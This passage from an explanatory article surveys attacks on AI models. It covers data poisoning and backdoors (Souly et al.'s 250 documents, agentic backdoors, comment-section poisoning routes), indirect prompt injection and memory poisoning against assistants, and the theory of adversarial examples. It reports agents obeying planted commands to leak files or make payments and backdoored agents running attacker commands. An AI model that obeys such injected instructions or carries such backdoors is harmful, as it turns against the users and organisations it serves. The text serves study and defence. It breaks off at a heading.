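The same test cannot settle the question about Pravda, because Llama's training data stop in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer. The number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl grew from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 one year later. A single monthly crawl has roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would make up only 0.002% of it. DFRLab expects them to skew future models on subjects relevant to Russian foreign policy. The small overall share doesn't rule out this forecast, because propaganda is concentrated on a few subjects.

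Research on Chinese state media shows how much this clustering can matter. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a large public collection of Chinese training text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the collection. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other people had copied the text across the web, so a developer who blocked official sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

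Waight and colleagues then tested the effect of such text by further training Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same subjects, or random Chinese web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

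The evidence for commercial models is less direct. Several could complete phrases typical of state media, and GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The researchers acknowledge that each finding could have an innocent explanation, but they argue that state influence on the training data is the best explanation for all of them. They think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional.

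A government has probably shifted the weights of commercial models without intending to. But no one has proven that Nightshade's users, the operators of Pravda, or others who have tried to do this have affected the weights of any frontier model.

### Instructions planted for agents

Attackers who target a model's inputs don't need anyone to train on their data. The best-known flaw of this kind is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot could then leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it and said that no customer had been affected. The blog Hive Security gives the flaw's official severity score as 9.3 out of 10, but describes the leak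 as if it had already happened at a company. EchoLeak shows that a widely used product was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, but it is not an example of criminals using the technique.

Criminals are interested, however. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl for hidden instructions to AI systems. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, had a language model judge the intent of each passage, and checked the results by hand. Most were pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, or attempts to make assistants recommend a particular business. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to delete all the files on the reader's computer, though the researchers thought the deletion instructions were unlikely to work.

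Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The search also left out most social media.

Security companies have described more ambitious attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes injections on live websites, including a scam page with hidden text meant to get its advertisement past an AI reviewer. These examples show what the attackers wanted, but not whether any agent paid or any reviewer was fooled.

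Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that sellers on closed criminal forums offer software that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions for AI assistants, from about $150 a month. A calendar invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may process the instructions unprompted. One of the PDF files contains an instruction to send every spreadsheet to an outside address, but Proofpoint doubts whether an assistant would process text in that part of the file.

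Proofpoint sells protection against attacks like these, so its predictions should be treated with caution. But it calls the techniques experimental for now and says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from researchers rather than from real attacks. It speculates that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still described wide exploitation as unproven in November.

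### Why a backdoor could go unnoticed

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that frontier models are free of backdoors, because attackers design backdoors to stay hidden. If the trigger is a sequence of three words, each from a list of 10,000 common ones, there are $10^{12}$ possible triggers, and a tester who tries a million at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. Outsiders also usually can't inspect the training data, and a developer that found a backdoor might prefer to fix it quietly.

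How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely the public would be to hear of an attack that had worked. Take someone who starts out thinking that a certain model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, and that the public would learn of it in only one case in twenty. After hearing nothing, that person should lower the estimate to

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.95}{0.10\times 0.95+0.90}\approx 9.5\%$$

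which is hardly a change. Propaganda is different, because it has to show up in ordinary answers to be of any use. If audits would catch a successful campaign four times out of five, finding nothing would cut the same 10% to about 2%. The low rates that Greene and Shapiro measured are therefore a reason to worry less about mass persuasion on Ukraine, but they are no reason to worry less about backdoors.

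## How much malicious training data does it take to corrupt a model?

The amount depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Researchers have used 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). The same number was not enough to plant a more dangerous backdoor in an agent, and making a model worse at everything takes far more. A larger training set offers protection if the attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, but not if a fixed number of documents is enough.

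### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

In the office's spam filter, an attacker planted a backdoor by getting emails with an odd reference number marked as "not spam". SpamBayes doesn't use the raw spam score of such a word directly. It pulls the score towards a neutral 0.5, and it pulls harder if few training emails contain the word:

$$f(w)=\frac{0.5\,c+n\cdot\text{score}(w)}{c+n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training emails that contain the word, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much evidence it takes to move the filter away from neutral. No genuine email contains the reference number, so its raw score is 0, and with $c=1$ the formula gives $f(w)=0.5/(1+n)$. One poisoned email lowers the score to 0.25, and nine lower it to 0.05. The score does not depend on the size of the training set, so nine emails have the same effect in a collection of ten thousand as in one of ten million.

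It is much harder for an attacker to make a common word look harmless. Suppose "invoice" occurs in 10% of spam and 10% of ham, so it scores 0.5. If the office has 5,000 emails of each kind, 100 extra ham emails containing the word lower its score to 0.46. With 50,000 of each kind, the same 100 emails lower it only to 0.496.

Similarly, when a language model learns to predict text, clean documents without the trigger don't show what should follow it, so they give the model no direct evidence against the attacker's version. But SpamBayes keeps a separate count for every word, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for many things, so training on unrelated clean text can damage a backdoor by accident.

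*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found a related contrast in a regression model simple enough to solve exactly, though the model doesn't cover backdoors. Each training example affects only one of many parameters. If a parameter has few clean examples, they can't outweigh a single poisoned one. The poison rate $\varepsilon$ then determines how many parameters go badly wrong, and the total error grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If every parameter has plenty of clean examples, the poison shifts each parameter slightly, and the error grows with $\varepsilon^2$. At a poison rate of 0.1%, ignoring constants, the error is 0.001 in the first case and 0.000001 in the second.

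To lower a model's overall quality, an attacker has to compete with clean data on every subject, so when Halder and colleagues measured this kind of damage, they used larger poison rates than backdoor studies do.

### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that corrupting a model takes a roughly fixed number of malicious documents. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an implausible amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents and varied the other conditions.

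The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making the best use of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

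The backdoor made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. An attacker might use this to stop a chatbot from working whenever it reads certain web pages. The researchers gave each model 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of what it wrote next. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share of its training data was more than twenty times smaller.

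If anything, the larger models were slightly easier to poison. In charts published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the two largest models began producing gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest needed more. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn, which could offset any dilution from the extra clean data.

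Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. Again, how often the trigger made the model switch language depended mainly on how many poisoned examples it had read. The main exception was that each poisoned example had less effect when many were packed into the same training step. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour, however many poisoned examples each step contains.

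They also trained some of the poisoned models on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how much depended on how they had mixed in the poison. With only three such runs, they did not claim to know why the mixing mattered. Clean data can evidently weaken a backdoor, even if it does little to stop the model from learning it.

Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the data. The model behaved normally without the trigger, even when given a similar-looking phrase. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

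These experiments have several limits. The two pretraining backdoors are about as simple as a backdoor can be, and even the 13-billion-parameter model is small next to today's largest. Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so their poisoned documents would be mixed with more clean text than in any of these runs. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. Anthropic itself calls the behaviours low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

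### A harder backdoor

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor with much higher stakes, meant to make an AI agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands on a computer. To work, the backdoor had to survive all of that clean training.

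The attack never worked in five runs with 250 poisoned documents, which covered all three model sizes. It often worked at a poison rate of 0.1%, which here meant around 500,000 documents. When the trigger was ordinary text that might occur in the user's own request, the largest agent ran the command in 50.9% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, those figures were 1.8% and 10.5%.

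The results between these extremes are erratic. The table shows the share of prompts on which the rare trigger, tested at the end of training, worked at least once in 32 attempts.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary widely between runs. When Hu and colleagues trained the largest model three times at the 0.1% rate, the same measure ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The table therefore can't establish a threshold, but it shows that 250 is not a universal number. The content of the documents also matters. At the same 0.1% rate, writing the poison differently cut the success of the ordinary trigger from 92.7% to 3.2%.

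Document counts are also a poor basis for comparison because the documents differed in length. Hu and colleagues' documents were about 200 tokens long, compared with an average of 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. But length probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Hu and colleagues' runs with 2,500 documents used slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues needed, and the attack still almost always failed. Either the behaviour is harder to learn or the later clean training removes most of it, and the experiments with few documents don't show which.

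### False medical claims

An attacker may not need a trigger. In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues made models more likely to give harmful medical answers by replacing just 0.001% of their training tokens with invented medical misinformation. In one experiment, this took about 2,000 false articles on vaccines in a training set of 100 billion tokens.

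The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical language models. This is probably the study's most important result, because a hospital choosing between models would look at those benchmarks. Few benchmark questions are likely to concern the claims an attacker chose, so a model can score well while being wrong about a particular vaccine.

Backdoors are at least as hard to notice from general benchmarks. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on these benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%.

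Accurate articles in the clean data contradict misinformation about vaccines. But as with state propaganda, the attacker only has to compete with the text on that one subject.

### Would the poison reach the training set?

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. A real attacker has to publish it somewhere and hope that a developer collects it. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their poison collected, not producing enough documents, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could fit in more poison by making the page longer.

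*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to poison training data. The first exploits the fact that some large datasets are lists of web addresses whose contents each user downloads later. The pages can change after the list is made, so someone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. The second targets sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's official snapshots copy articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can time an edit to land in the snapshot before other editors undo it. According to Souly and colleagues, this work implied that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. That share of Dolma is more than a thousand times the share of training data that poisoned their largest model.

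Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out two gaps in earlier work. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version of the dataset, and most of the rest comes from ordinary websites. Earlier work also ignored the filters that developers apply to their data before training. Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comment sections, where people can add text to pages they don't own, and estimated how often a malicious comment would end up in a finished dataset.

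They split the estimate into three steps:

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.
2. They replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with malicious ones and ran the software that extracts plain text from a page. It kept 71.9% of the comments.
3. They ran the extracted pages through the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules about matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a test for English 40.4% of those, and a quality score 47.1% of what was left. Together that is about 5.5%.

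Multiplying the steps gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013=0.13\%$$

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about $250/0.0013 \approx 190{,}000$ pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The filters did little to target malicious comments specifically, letting through 5.5% of pages with malicious comments and 7.2% of pages with natural ones. Poisoning pages through advertisements did not work because the crawler saves a page before its advertisements load.

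The figure of 190,000 may be too high because it includes the 96.6% of pages that have no comment section. An attacker could skip those, leaving only about 6,300. The figure may also be too low because many sites have protections against automated posting that are not visible in a saved page. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming them, and tested only one developer's filters.

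A bigger problem is that nobody has shown that 250 short comments can plant a backdoor. The malicious comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents that planted the gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters, and not just the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments to match the 420,000 tokens in 250 of those documents, and would have to try to post on more than six million random pages.

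Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to test whether this would shift the models' preferences. They then measured how often a model assigned a new statement a higher probability when it favoured the attacker's company than when the names were swapped. For the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the training data raised this share from 52.5% to 63.7%.

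Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions (instruction tuning) removed most of the effect, although none of the tuning data addressed the poison. The larger models lost more of the effect. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. In contrast, Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived clean training better in larger models. One possible reason is that instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about companies, but never includes the backdoor's trigger. The models and training data also differed, so this is only a guess.

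### Count or share?

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the fixed number. They had a model write short answers to everyday questions, with instructions to favour a target such as Catholicism. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models still picked up the preference, and became much more likely to name Catholicism when asked for their favourite religion.

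The researchers then mixed in clean answers. Doubling the poisoned examples from 2,000 to 4,000 did not change how well the poisoning worked when the clean examples also doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000, which kept the poisoned share at 40%. Draganov and colleagues note that this contrasts with the findings of Souly and colleagues.

An obvious explanation would be that count matters for backdoors and share matters for behaviour without a trigger. The experiments on company preferences, which used no trigger, suggest that this is too simple. Because Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens per parameter, their results allow a rough comparison of models that read similar amounts of poison at very different rates:

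| Poisoned tokens read | Model | Poison rate | Shift before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 260,000 | 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| about 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| about 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| about 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

In each pair, the poisoned share of the training data differs tenfold, but the shift is nearly the same. Model size also differs, so the shifts could be similar partly because larger models learn more from each example. Still, the amount of poisoned data predicts the shift much better than its share does.

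A more plausible explanation is that the result depends on how much of the clean data bears on the same behaviour. Ordinary web text seldom compares Boeing with Airbus and never contains a made-up trigger, so adding more of it hardly weakens the poison. The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues also fits this explanation. They increased the number of harmless questions in the clean data a hundredfold, but always kept the number of clean refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples, so the extra data had little to do with the behaviour the attacker wanted to change.

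In the experiment on hidden preferences, every clean answer was relevant. The poison there was a faint slant spread over thousands of answers to everyday questions, and the clean examples showed the model how to answer the same kind of question without the slant. If each poisoned answer pulls the model's style by an amount $d$ and each clean answer pulls it by nothing, the average pull is

$$\frac{n_p\cdot d+n_c\cdot 0}{n_p+n_c}=\varepsilon d$$

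where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean answers. Doubling both leaves the average unchanged, which is what Draganov and colleagues observed. A trigger followed by gibberish works differently, because each poisoned document shows the whole behaviour and no clean document shows an alternative.

The amounts of poisoned data also differ enormously. An attacker can realistically reach a 40% share only by supplying much of a fine-tuning set, for example by publishing a dataset that others reuse. Anyone who can get text onto the web can plant a few hundred documents. If this account is right, adding clean data at random will dilute a general slant but do little against a rare trigger.

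## How do malicious inputs make a soundly trained model fail?

Even a model that learned only from clean data can fail when an attacker controls its inputs. Image classifiers fail because many tiny changes can add up to a large one, and because they rely on patterns that people don't notice. Language models can fail because they receive instructions and content as one stream of text and have learned to tell the two apart only from examples.

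### Many small changes add up

The simplest classifier gives every feature a weight and adds up the results. For a grey image, the features are the brightnesses $x_i$ of its $n$ pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the score is

$$s(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

where $b$ is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ and wants to lower the score. The best choice is to darken every pixel that has a positive weight and brighten every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by $\epsilon|w_i|$, so together they lower it by

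$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

A classifier that gives each pixel a weight of 0.02 or −0.02 might score a 10,000-pixel image at +1. Changing one pixel's brightness by 0.01 is too faint to notice and moves the score by only 0.0002. But 10,000 such changes, each chosen to lower the score, move it from +1 to −1, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. In a 100-pixel image, changing every pixel this way would lower the score by only 0.02.

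Random noise of the same strength is far less harmful because about half the changes raise the score and half lower it. The typical net change in the score is $\epsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, which here is 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. A classifier can therefore handle random noise well and still be easy to attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits.

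### From weights to gradients

A neural network does not compute a single weighted sum, but for small changes it behaves roughly as if it did. If $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$, the loss becomes approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel $i$ gets brighter. The gradient takes the place of the weights, so the attacker moves each pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Computing it is cheap, because training a network already requires a very similar calculation.

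Goodfellow and colleagues used one such step to make a neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. A network trained on digits with random noise still misclassified at least 86% of the altered digits.

The approximation gets worse as the changes grow, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran a 100-step attack on a standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier's accuracy fell to 66.5% when the attack could change each colour value by 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary image file records. At 3/255, it fell to 3.7%.

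Attackers can often do without the target's gradients by training a similar model, computing adversarial examples for it and using those against the target. This works because many adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. They tested adversarial examples made for a deep network on a much simpler, nearly linear classifier. When both models got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

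### Is local linearity the cause?

Researchers still disagree about why neural networks are so sensitive to these changes. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this sensitivity to linearity. Engineers build networks largely from linear parts because these are easier to train, and linear functions let small changes add up.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) directly tested whether linearity explains adversarial examples. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each. If linearity were the whole explanation, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. In the paper's tests, they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The success of many-step attacks also counts against this explanation, because a single step would work just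 as well on a truly linear function.

These results rule out the strict version of the theory. The basic arithmetic still holds, because small changes can add up whenever the gradient predicts reasonably well how the network behaves near the input. But the arithmetic does not explain why a network would give weight to thousands of faint details.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks use these details because they really do help. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

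$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0$$

It is fragile if an attacker's permitted changes can reverse that agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

An image classifier can recognize a dog by its ears, which are hard to alter without a visible change. A faint texture that happens to be common in photographs of dogs may work just as well, but an attacker can easily erase it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not push the classifier to rely on the ears rather than the texture.

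To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looked completely mislabelled:

1. They took a CIFAR-10 photograph, for example of a dog, and picked another class, such as cat.
2. They altered the photograph very slightly until a standard classifier called it a cat. To a person it still showed a dog.
3. They labelled it "cat", and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

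When the researchers picked the new labels at random, the new classifier classified 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a classifier trained normally. It should have learned nothing useful if the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier. In a harder version, every class always received the same wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, although one that went by visible shapes would have called real dogs cats.

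This is the best experiment in the debate, because the researchers changed the features available for learning and measured the result. The fragile features are in the data, so separately trained models learn many of the same ones, which would explain why attacks transfer between models. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that attacks transferred most often to those that learned most from the mislabelled images. Making a network robust could also reduce its accuracy, since a network that ignores fragile features gives up useful information.

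Fragile features don't account for every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. Crawford and colleagues reproduced the result of the mislabelling experiment, then looked for adversarial examples of another kind. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting points. If an altered image fooled the original but left the copies' outputs almost unchanged, they attributed its success to a flaw in the original alone. Such cases made up 64.3% of successful attacks at a limit of 1/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the most common limit in research on CIFAR-10. The method assumes that all the copies learn the same features from the data, which may not be exactly true. Even so, fragile features seem to explain nearly all successful attacks on ordinary classifiers at the usual limit.

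### The geometric account

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images a network confidently assigns to a class, including images no camera would take. They argue that this set is so large that every image is close to it. By comparison, a random point in a room is usually far from a thin wire, but always close to an object that fills nearly the whole room.

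A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can vary in 3,072 independent directions. Salvatore and colleagues started with random noise and followed the gradient until the network classified the image as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They repeated this many times. The resulting images still looked like noise and varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of any one class varied in only 10 to 20.

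The researchers then compared 18 networks and found that the more robust a network was, the fewer directions the images it classified confidently varied in, and the farther those images were from random noise. Even in the most robust networks, these images varied in about 250 directions. But in a few of those networks' classes with the fewest directions, searches that began from noise ended in recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer.

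This correlation is striking, but the high number could be a result of the network's sensitivity to small changes rather than the cause of it. Each search began from noise that already varied in every direction and stopped as soon as the network was confident. If a tiny change was enough to make it confident, the final images would still vary in almost every direction.

Salvatore and colleagues also calculated distances for a simplified case in which the confident images form an ellipsoid. The expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. But an attacker who may change each of an image's 3,072 numbers by up to 8/255 can cover a squared distance of at most $3072\times(8/255)^2\approx 3$. The calculation therefore supports the idea that more dimensions mean shorter distances, but it doesn't explain why such small attacks work.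 In the real networks, however, the squared distance fell towards zero.

### Features that share space

Another explanation is that networks store features in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, just as seven arrows on a flat sheet cannot. Pushing along one direction therefore also pushes along some of the others, and an attacker can combine many of these small side effects.

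Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small artificial networks in which they could calculate the best attack from the angles between features. Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random changes. As the networks' arrangements of features became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) raises the possibility that superposition is the main cause.

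These explanations conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The same network could learn fragile features from its data, represent more features than it has dimensions, and respond to them almost linearly.

### One stream of text

Nobody can change a word by 1%, so attacks on language models usually look different. Often the attacker just writes an instruction.

Suppose an employee asks the office's AI assistant to summarise an email. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the email into a single sequence of tokens, and the model predicts its reply from that sequence one token at a time. Markers show who supplied each part, and developers train the model to follow instructions from the developer and the user but to treat text from tools, such as the email, only as information.

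The model learns from examples to use the email's content without obeying instructions in it, but nothing in the network enforces this distinction. Tokens from the email pass through the same calculations as tokens from the employee. Developers can't simply cut off the email's influence, because a summary has to depend on the email's content.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how well four open models keep track of the markers. They put identical passages of web text after each type of marker and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. They then gave the models messages from real users, marked as tool output. The way these messages were written outweighed the marker, and on average the probe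 still rated them 76% to 88% likely to be from the user, depending on the model, and at most 20% likely to be from a tool.

This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid a command to send out a private file in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied the wording around it over 1,000 attempts. The agent obeyed in 2% of the attempts where the probe rated the command least like a user's, and in 70% of those where the probe rated it most like a user's. The models they probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones might distinguish the sources better.

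### Indirect injection and jailbreaks

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that once a model reads web pages, emails or code on a user's behalf, strangers can prompt it too. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot, among other systems. Text hidden from the user on a web page could change how the chatbot behaved when it read the page.

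In a jailbreak, the model correctly identifies who is asking but fails to refuse a harmful request. An injected request may be harmless in itself. If it tells the assistant to send out invoices, for example, an employee could legitimately ask for the same thing. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore does little to protect it against injection.

### The comparison with SQL injection

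Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. In both attacks, a system treats an outsider's data as an instruction. Many websites store their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly built site pastes whatever a visitor types into a form directly into a command. If the visitor types a piece of SQL, the database may run it, which may let the visitor read or change everything stored there.

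In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warns that comparing the two attacks can mislead engineers into expecting the same fix to work for both. SQL has a formal grammar, so a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. In a parameterised query, the website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database never interprets the text as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation and only predicts the next token, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

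He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable".

Next-token prediction alone doesn't make it inevitable that a model will follow instructions from strangers, and better training could make this very rare. But training doesn't block malicious instructions for every possible input, as a parameterised database query does for injected commands. It leaves an error rate, so an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until the model follows it.

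### Poisoned collections and memories

One malicious text can affect many users or sessions if it is stored where AI systems can retrieve it. Many assistants search a collection of documents, such as a company's files. Greshake and colleagues noted that attackers could plant instructions in these collections as well as on web pages.

The attack works only if the search retrieves the attacker's document and the model then accepts its claims or follows its instructions. A large collection offers little protection. If an assistant reads the five best matches from a million documents, one malicious document among them is a fifth of the documents it reads. That document competes only with others on the same subject, just as posts do when they fill data voids (web searches with few relevant results).

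If an agent has a persistent memory, deleting the original document may not end the attack. Suppose the office's assistant reads a stranger's email in March and saves a note that a supplier has new bank details. In May, an employee asks it to pay that supplier, and it looks up the note. The email is no longer in the input, and the note may look as if it came from the office itself.

Greshake and colleagues described this kind of persistence in 2023 and warned that an assistant able to read and send email could spread an injection to other people's assistants, like a computer worm. In O'Flaherty (2026), *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that a planted falsehood may resurface weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. This is expert opinion rather than measurement, but it follows from how these memories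 work.

A weak attack gets more chances to succeed if it persists across sessions. If an injection in an email works 30% of the time and affects only the session in which the assistant reads it, the expected number of compromised sessions is 0.3. If the assistant saves the injection as a note, uses that note in 1% of the next 2,000 sessions and acts on it in 30% of those, the expected number is $2000\times 0.01\times 0.3=6$. Deleting the email would not prevent any of these, because the office would also have to find and delete the note.

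## Does robustness cost accuracy?

Making image classifiers robust has usually lowered their accuracy, but the loss has shrunk. In 2017, making a classifier of small photographs moderately robust lowered its standard accuracy by about eight percentage points. The best robust classifiers are now within about one point of an ordinary model, or closer to three in a fairer comparison. For some tasks a loss of accuracy is theoretically unavoidable, but for photographs much of it seems to come from too little training data and imperfect training methods.

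### Adversarial training

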